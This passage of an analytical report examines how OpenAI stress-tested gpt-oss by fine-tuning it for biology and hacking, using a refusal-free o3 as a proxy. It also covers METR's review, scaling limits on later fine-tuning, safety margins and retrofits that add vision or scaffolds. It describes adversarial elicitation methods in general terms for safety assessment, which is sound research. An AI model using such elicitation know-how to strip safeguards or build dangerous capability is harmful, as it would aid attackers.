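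OpenAI's hardest hacking test used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model, including o3, completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues report some success when the models received hints, but in the model card OpenAI reports no success even with hints.

OpenAI ran only 30 trials per test, so even with a score of zero, the true success rate could be as high as 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. It was probably much lower, given how the models failed.

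### What o3 could and could not bound

Wallace and colleagues' "upper-bound proxy" was a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. It set an upper bound on what attackers could get from the ordinary o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions, but not on what they could get from gpt-oss.

The stand-in meets the conditions for that purpose fairly well. It has the same knowledge and reasoning as the ordinary o3, and attackers can't alter o3's weights, so the most they can get is a model that answers everything. For hacking, OpenAI used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7 percent of the time.

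Using an upper bound on the existing danger as the baseline for judging a new release makes the added danger look smaller than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the version of o3 without refusals scores 60, attackers can get only 50 from the ordinary o3, and fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 57. Comparing 57 with 60 suggests that gpt-oss gives attackers nothing new, but it gives them seven points more than they could get from the ordinary o3.

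OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that did no better than o3 on the relevant tests was presumably below High too. This is a good argument about the versions that OpenAI tested, but it would cover retrofits that nobody had built only if o3's lead were larger than anything those retrofits could add. o3 led by three points on professional hacking challenges and trailed on one biology test. A better scaffold could easily add more than three points, so the assessor would have to give o3 the same scaffold before treating its score as a ceiling.

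### Perplexity Deep Research as R1 with a browser

The other stand-in was for a rival model, DeepSeek R1, with web browsing. OpenAI ran R1 without a browser in its own biology tests. To estimate how much a browser would add, it tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial tool that searches the web and writes reports.

Perplexity's tool is best understood as one existing retrofit of R1, which gives a lower bound on what R1 could do with a browser and falls well short of an upper bound. Perplexity built it for general research, and someone who trained R1 to search for biology in particular might do better. Wallace and colleagues also could not be sure what model they were testing, because only press coverage and posts on X suggested that the tool was built on R1.

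For this decision, underestimating the rival models was the safer error. If R1 with a good browser was more capable than the Perplexity tool, then gpt-oss added less to what attackers already had. Wallace and colleagues also admit that they did not fine-tune any of the rival models or give them all the same tools, which errs in the same direction. Their figures for the rivals are too low, so the real advantage of gpt-oss was probably smaller than they measured.

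### Added vision

Gpt-oss accepts only text, and OpenAI counted this in the model's favour. According to the model card, the text-only design "inherently limits applicability in visually-dependent laboratory contexts". This limit applies to the model as released, but others can add vision.

None of the tests that OpenAI describes covered this. Its researchers did not train a vision adapter or give the model written descriptions of images. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they ran every model, including o3, on only the 101 of 322 questions that need no picture. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge gaps such as small datasets, simple scaffolds and the lack of further pre-training, but not the lack of vision.

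The omission matters because the assumed attacker could have afforded an adapter like the one for GLM-5.2, a language model more than six times the size of gpt-oss-120b. This kind of adapter was well known by 2025.

OpenAI's o3 was a suitable stand-in for gpt-oss with added vision, although OpenAI did not use it this way. The company had trained o3 with similar methods, and o3 can process images. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in biology, and its standard biology assessment includes a virology test with pictures. If o3 was at least as good as the fine-tuned gpt-oss on text, and had better vision than an adapter would provide, then gpt-oss with added vision should also have been below High.

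This argument makes the omission less serious, but it has two weak points. First, the fine-tuned gpt-oss had special biology training that o3 lacked, so o3's lead on text was small or, on one test, absent. Second, o3 was itself close to the threshold. METR, which reviewed the experiments, notes that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. It fell short on the fourth, which involved finding errors in published procedures, and on the new test with unpublished procedures. Training o3 on the same data as gpt-oss and testing it on the 221 image questions would have been a much better check.

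### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. METR saw an early draft, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. In the model card, OpenAI gives only a combined figure for all the reviewers, 11 out of 22.

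Several of the changes improved the tests. METR asked for training data more like the test on published procedures, so OpenAI added the procedures with planted errors. An earlier version of that test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran every model again. OpenAI also reported how much of each failure came from refusals. But it declined to pick the best of several attempts on all its tests, because it expected little gain.

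METR remained dissatisfied on one urgent point, that OpenAI had not published the scores that would make a model High or its reasons for choosing them. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology, but did not share them. So even with the best stand-in, outsiders can see that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the threshold.

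The review also had a narrow scope. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR was not asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a well-meaning biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. Anyone could download that model, including people with no money or skill. The seven-figure budget limits only what an attacker can do alone, so it does not account for retrained models the attacker could download.

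METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed one reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request.

### Whether the tests justified the release

The best argument for the release is that keeping gpt-oss private would have denied attackers very little. They could already download DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and on most biology tests at least one of these scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, even though nobody had tuned them for biology. In the hacking tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss still failed on the easy networks. OpenAI had also gone further in testing than other developers of open models. It used better training tools than it expected an attacker to have, and outsiders reviewed the work.

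This justifies the decision but doesn't establish an upper bound. Fine-tuning by one team, however skilled, measures only the best version of the model that team managed to build. In the model card, OpenAI describes its biology tests as "designed to test the upper-bound capabilities of the model", but says the professional hacking results "likely represent lower bounds", since better scaffolding could raise them substantially. "Lower bounds" is the more accurate description for both fields. Wallace and colleagues used basic scaffolds and hacking data that contained no real, previously unknown flaws. They also name several improvements they did not try, such as having the model delegate work to copies of itself or combining it with other models.

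OpenAI also assumed a budget for attackers but did not specify a date. An attacker in late 2026 can use much stronger models to write training data and scaffolds for gpt-oss. The people who have since published modified versions of gpt-oss did not have to stay within OpenAI's assumptions.

The comparison with rivals has a different weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If every developer releases a model because it is only three points better than the last one, ten releases can raise the level by 30 points without any large step. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A true upper bound on gpt-oss would have avoided this problem, because OpenAI could have compared it directly with a fixed threshold.

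On the published evidence, the release was reasonable in August 2025 because it added little to the existing danger. The case that no feasible retrofit could bring gpt-oss to High is weaker. For biology, it depends heavily on o3 being safely below a threshold that only OpenAI can see.

### Later open-weight releases

Before gpt-oss, critics had asked for this kind of testing. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that developers underestimate danger when they don't test versions trained for a dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and the former employee found limited evidence that it had followed through. The gpt-oss experiments were a clear example of this testing.

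Casper and colleagues examined ten widely downloaded model families of 2025 and found reported tests of this kind only for gpt-oss. They caution that developers may run tests they do not report.

Expectations have since risen. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They want developers to consider what actors with resources comparable to the developer's own could extract from the weights, which is a stronger attacker than OpenAI assumed. Under their framework, developers would also repeat the relevant tests whenever a model's tools or agentic abilities change materially.

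The best-documented open releases of 2026 relied more on outside testing and delay. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, and the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing the model on July 8. CAISI (2026) found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released in February. The weights had already been public for three weeks, so defenders could use the result, but it came too late to affect the release.

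Testers got access to Kimi K3 earlier. Moonshot made the model available on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the two bodies' joint test of its hacking skills. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but never managed to run code of its own choosing in 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

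The agencies turned off the safeguards of the American closed models for this comparison, much as OpenAI had removed o3's refusals. They could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals probably lowered its scores little. But testing a model as its developer trained it gives only a lower bound on what it could do after others modify it.

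Z.AI went further in August with the staged release of GLM-5.3 described earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks of evaluation with its security partners. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, a researcher at Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. Despite the delay, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning on August 17 about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

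Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. OpenAI did something similar to gpt-oss in its hacking experiment, but Z.AI released the resulting model. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Z.AI had already done much of the specialised training, an ordinary test of GLM-5.3 may come closer to the upper limit of its hacking ability than an ordinary test of gpt-oss did. It reveals less about biology, or about what a better scaffold could add.

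Some of these assessments still do not cover vision. Reflection excluded the image questions from its virology results for Beam, as OpenAI had from its own results 15 months earlier.

A developer who wanted to repeat OpenAI's exercise now would also need a different reference model. Scoring below o3 was reassuring because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the smallest and cheapest, as High in both biology and hacking. An open model can therefore score below all three and still be dangerous. And o3 is unlikely to work as a ceiling for the best open models, since CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months after o3.

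## What later modifications of released models have added

People have been modifying open models long enough for researchers to check whether estimates made at release would have held. One study of further training on text covers thousands of models, and its results are fairly reassuring outside mathematics. The evidence on added vision, longer context and scaffolds is limited to individual cases, in which the proxies did less well.

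### The best scores at each level of training

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how high a model's scores can go after further training, given only the computing power used in its original training. They took the scores of about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and tested more than 2,000 others. Many of these were variants that people had made from base models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

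An ordinary regression draws a curve through the middle of the data. Zhang and colleagues wanted a curve near the top, with 98 percent of the models on or below it, and they found it with quantile regression. If a model's score is $r$ above the curve (negative if below), the method assigns a penalty of

$$\max(0.98\,r,\; -0.02\,r)$$

and picks the curve with the smallest total. A model above the curve therefore costs 49 times as much as one the same distance below. Moving the curve up helps with the models above it and hurts with those below, and the two effects balance when 2 percent of the models are above.

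The curve has an S shape:

$$q(F) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+b\log_{10}F)}}.$$

$F$ is the number of operations used to train the base model. The curve's lowest possible value is $y_0$ and its highest is $y_0+L$. Zhang and colleagues did not allow $b$ to be negative, so the curve never falls as training compute rises. At $10^{24}$ operations, it gives 54 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and 56 percent on MMLU-Pro.

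An assessor could use this curve as a proxy by looking up the best results people have achieved with any model that had a similar amount of training, instead of testing one related model.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curve lasts by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods: one up to June 2024, then the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the curve on each period and checked it against the next. The share of new models on or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent on four of the six tests: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, a set of varied reasoning puzzles and a set of long stories that require deduction. A shortfall of two points would mean that 4 percent of models beat the curve, twice as many as intended.

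In mathematics, the ceiling kept rising. More models from mid-2024 than expected beat the curve that Zhang and colleagues had fitted to earlier ones, and the same happened to a lesser extent on a test of following instructions. In a separate estimate based on model size, the 98th percentile for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end on the hard mathematics problems, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. These figures include newer base models, so they overstate what anyone could have added to an old one.

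Some of the rise in mathematics scores could come from models having been trained on the test problems. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with a newer competition, AIME 2025, and found no clear sign of it, but that check could not detect leaks of the older MATH problems.

### New variants of old models

The leaderboard closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues compared its last curve with models released over the following year, separating new variants of old base models from new families such as Qwen3. The old base models most closely match the assessor's problem because their original training could no longer change.

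The curve stayed above the best later scores on every test except mathematics, where several models beat it. Those models seem to have come from the new families. So an assessor who used the curve in early 2025 to estimate the best scores an existing base model could reach with further training would have been about right a year later.

People were still modifying the old models. The leaderboard received 113 variants of Llama 3 8B in the third quarter of 2024 and 197 in the first quarter of 2025, almost a year after Meta released it. But the people with the best new methods may have preferred newer base models, in which case the old ones never got the strongest modifications available.

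The gain from further training depends on the kind of task. The original base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. So a base model's score at release is a better guide to how much it could know after fine-tuning than to how well it could reason.

The curve also leaves out the top 2 percent of models by design. Two percent of 197 variants is about four, and a single dangerous variant is enough to cause harm. Zhang and colleagues had good reasons not to use the maximum. It tends to rise with the number of models, even if nobody's methods improve, and one dubious result can determine it. In their example, a variant of Llama 3.2 1B with a name that begins "Benchmaxx" scored 83 percent on the reasoning puzzles, while the next best variant of the same model scored 36. They did not investigate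 the cause, but they point out that several people usually reproduce a real improvement. An assessor could wait for others to reproduce such a result if the model ran on the developer's servers, but would have to investigate it at once if the weights were open.

A larger limit is that all six tests consist of written questions that the models answered without tools, so the curve doesn't measure the effect of adding an image encoder or a web browser. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even a new kind of training could raise the ceiling. This would show up as too many models above the curve in the next period, which for open weights would be after the release.

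### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues, who expressed improvements as a factor of extra training compute, called that factor the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, a researcher:

1. measures the score of a model trained with compute $F$;
2. adds the improvement and measures the new score;
3. estimates the compute $F'$ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the new score;
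4. divides $F'$ by $F$.

One example is a method that trains a checker to judge each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. It raised the score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times as much training compute scored 20 points higher than the original model without the checker. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the method's gain is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

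These are some of their other estimates. The costs do not include labour.

| Improvement | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Agent scaffold for programming (LATS) | over 10 | none | 80 times |
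| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |

The figures date from 2023 and are mainly of historical interest, because developers now train models before release to reason step by step and use tools. Later modifications cannot add those gains again.

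The measure is also unreliable where more training barely helps. On one mathematics test, Davidson and colleagues' method gave a gain of 1.2 million for cleaned data combined with majority voting, a figure they consider implausible. The gain has no meaning when the unmodified model cannot do the task at all, and they mention running code and browsing the web as examples. Adding vision is similar, because no amount of extra text would let a text-only model accept a photograph.

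*ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent figure, in percentage points instead of compute. It describes software that automatically trains a model on a chosen task over several rounds. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small open model, the average gain across 13 tasks was 17 points, and the largest, in programming, was 42. Each task was limited to 24 hours or three rounds on the equivalent of eight Nvidia H20 chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, that would cost at most about $400 per task, which a hobbyist could pay. But a base model has not had the further training that developers normally give a model before people use it. Some of the gain probably replaces that training, and the same software might add much less to a finished model.

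### Setting a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer for later improvements by restricting a model before it reaches the level of capability they consider dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10 percent of the time, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

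A developer could also calculate the margin from the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that scores on a test rise by $s$ points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and that the developer expects later improvements worth a factor of $G$. The margin is then

$$m = s \log_{10} G.$$

If $s$ is 10 and $G$ is 20, the margin is 13 points. With a danger threshold of 60, the developer would publish the weights only if the model scored below 47. If $G$ were 5 instead, the margin would be 7 points and the model would have to score below 53.

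This calculation is only as accurate as its two inputs. A margin of 13 points would have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow test, where one new scaffold added 66 points. The formula also fails where a margin is most needed. If larger models without tools all score near zero on a hacking test, $s$ and the margin are also near zero, even though access to a command line might raise all their scores. For new inputs and tools, a stand-in that can use them is a better guide than any multiple of training compute.

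Few developers explain their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by SaferAI, graded the safety policies of 12 companies on how they account for improvements after training. For full marks, a company had to explain how it includes such improvements in its tests, or state the size of its margin and justify it with forecasts. Seven of the 12 scored 10 percent or less. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with 50 percent. Microsoft earned its score partly by promising to retest its models at least every six months.

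The review covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. It also leaves out several of the companies whose models people modify most, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (the developer of the GLM models), because they had not published a policy to grade.

### Vision for gpt-oss in three weeks

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open models, on August 5, 2025. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview* (2025) lists text as the model's only input, and OpenAI had counted this text-only design as a limit on the model's use in laboratories. A version with vision appeared 21 days later, on August 26, according to the release table of InternVL (2025), a series of open vision models from the research group OpenGVLab. Mixpeek's *InternVL3_5-GPT-OSS-20B-A4B-Preview* lists the new version's two components as OpenAI's model and a 300-million-parameter image encoder.

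The new version scored 72.6 percent on MMMU, about the same as GLM-5.2 with its small adapter, although GLM-5.2 has around 35 times as many parameters. The scores are only roughly comparable because the two teams tested under different conditions, but they suggest that a more thorough retrofit of GLM-5.2 could do considerably better than the adapter did.

Whether a stand-in would have given a true upper bound depends on which one the assessor chose. *InternVL3.5* (2025) reports scores on these three visual tests and four others. InternVL3-38B is from the previous generation, so an assessor could have tested it before the release of gpt-oss.

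| Model | MMMU | MathVista | MathVision | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b with vision | 72.6 | 78.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| InternVL3-38B | 70.1 | 75.1 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 72.6 | 73.1 | 59.7 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 72.0 | 74.1 |

InternVL3-38B's scores would have been too low as an upper bound on four of the seven tests, even though the model is almost twice as large as gpt-oss-20b. It fell furthest short on MathVision, by nearly 19 points, probably because gpt-oss is better at mathematical reasoning. GPT-5-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, has a higher average but falls five points short on MathVista. Only GPT-5 scored higher on every test. It came out two days after gpt-oss, so OpenAI could have used it as a proxy, but an outside assessor would have had to wait for its release.

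The retrofit could also be improved. InternVL3.5-8B, a much smaller model in the same series, has a higher average (60.3), so gpt-oss seems to have benefited less from added vision than other language models did. UCSC-VLAA's *Well Formed Ill Grounded Visual Alignment Gaps Where GPT OSS Falls Short* examined this weakness by comparing gpt-oss with a Qwen model given vision in the same way. The researchers then published a new training dataset meant to connect vision and reasoning better. Anyone who works on gpt-oss now can start from their analysis and data.

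### A short record of retrofits

The table adds four cases described in earlier sections. A stand-in "held" if it scored at least as high as the retrofit on the test shown.

| Model and release date | Ability added | Delay | What it took | Score before and after | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, April 2024 | 128,000-token window | none with ReRoPE, about a year with DPE | no training | RULER: 0 to 48.5, then 56.1 | no sibling yet |
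| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | vision, through a small model that describes images | under a year | about 12,000 training examples for the describer | MathVision: 42.6 to 48.5 | GPT-4o, 36.4: failed |
| Qwen3-Coder, July 2025 | long texts, through a recursive scaffold | under six months | no training | OOLONG-Pairs: 0.1 to 23.1 | GPT-5 reading directly, 0.1: failed |
| gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | vision | 21 days | image encoder and training | MMMU: 72.6 after | GPT-5, 81.8: held |
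| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | vision | under six months | adapter of 50 million parameters | MMMU-Pro: 42.3 to 56.8 | Kimi K2.5, 78.5: held |

The two failures have different causes. GPT-4o was worse at mathematics than DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 lacked the scaffold that Qwen3-Coder had. In both cases, the assessor would have chosen a proxy with the ability that the released model lacked, but the estimate would still have been too low.

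The Llama 3 case shows a timing problem, because Llama 3.1, the obvious stand-in, did not exist when Llama 3 was released. Developers often add an ability to their own models one generation later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another case, where developers extended their open text model to images. The new 70-billion-parameter version also beats its predecessor on every benchmark in the developers' comparison, so it would probably reason well enough to stand in for the old model, but the old model's weights were already public by the time it existed.

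Five cases are too few to estimate how often stand-ins fail, and researchers are more likely to publish a retrofit that works than one that doesn't. None of the tests measures a dangerous ability. The finding about delays is more robust, because one quick success shows that others could have been as quick.

A list of single retrofits may also understate how much people can add by building on each other's work. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied how members of r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run open models, adapt those models. Most of the fixes and extensions members suggested were small, but they accumulated. In one case, a single fine-tuning experiment grew into a family of models built by several volunteers.

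### Whether current models have much left to give

Some safety researchers argue that every current model can do much more than anyone has yet got it to do. When OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew most of what people would later get it to do with better prompts and scaffolds. Companies now put far more effort into building the next model than into studying the last one, so unexplored ability may accumulate. If so, a model that tests just below a danger threshold could already exceed it. With open weights, an assessor would have to be better at drawing out ability than both today's engineers and those of the next five or ten years.

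Sceptics reply that the gap has probably not grown since GPT-4. Developers now use large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for whatever works and so brings out much of its easily reached ability. Performance on the tasks a developer trained for then gives a rough ceiling for similar but messier tasks. Sceptics also point out that METR worked hard to improve its scaffolds and gained little compared with what it would have gained by waiting six months for a better model. When current models fail, the cause often looks like a limit of intelligence that no prompt would fix.

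If nobody can name a task that a current model could do with better help, that is weak evidence that no such task exists, because nobody could have named most of GPT-3's uses in 2020 either. Reasoning models also count against the sceptics, since they showed that a new kind of training could add a great deal to existing base models. But the argument from unknown abilities gives no estimate of how large those abilities are, and taken alone it would rule out releasing any model, however weak.

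The evidence from released models supports each side on different tasks. The sceptics are mostly right about written tests of knowledge, where a year of further work on old base models did not raise scores above the limit that Zhang and colleagues had estimated. Further training added much more in mathematics. Some of the largest gains came from retrofits that gave a model a new type of input or a new way of reading long texts, and reinforcement learning on text would not have revealed these gains in advance.

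Biological misuse may be an exception to the sceptics' case. Developers train their models extensively to write code, but have little reason to train them to help with weapons and often train them to refuse. Even some people who doubt there is a large general gap think a determined effort could get much more help with biological weapons out of existing models. OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss raised the model's biology scores but left it below o3 on average. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. They called for ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks, and for more investment in society's defences against biological and computer attacks.
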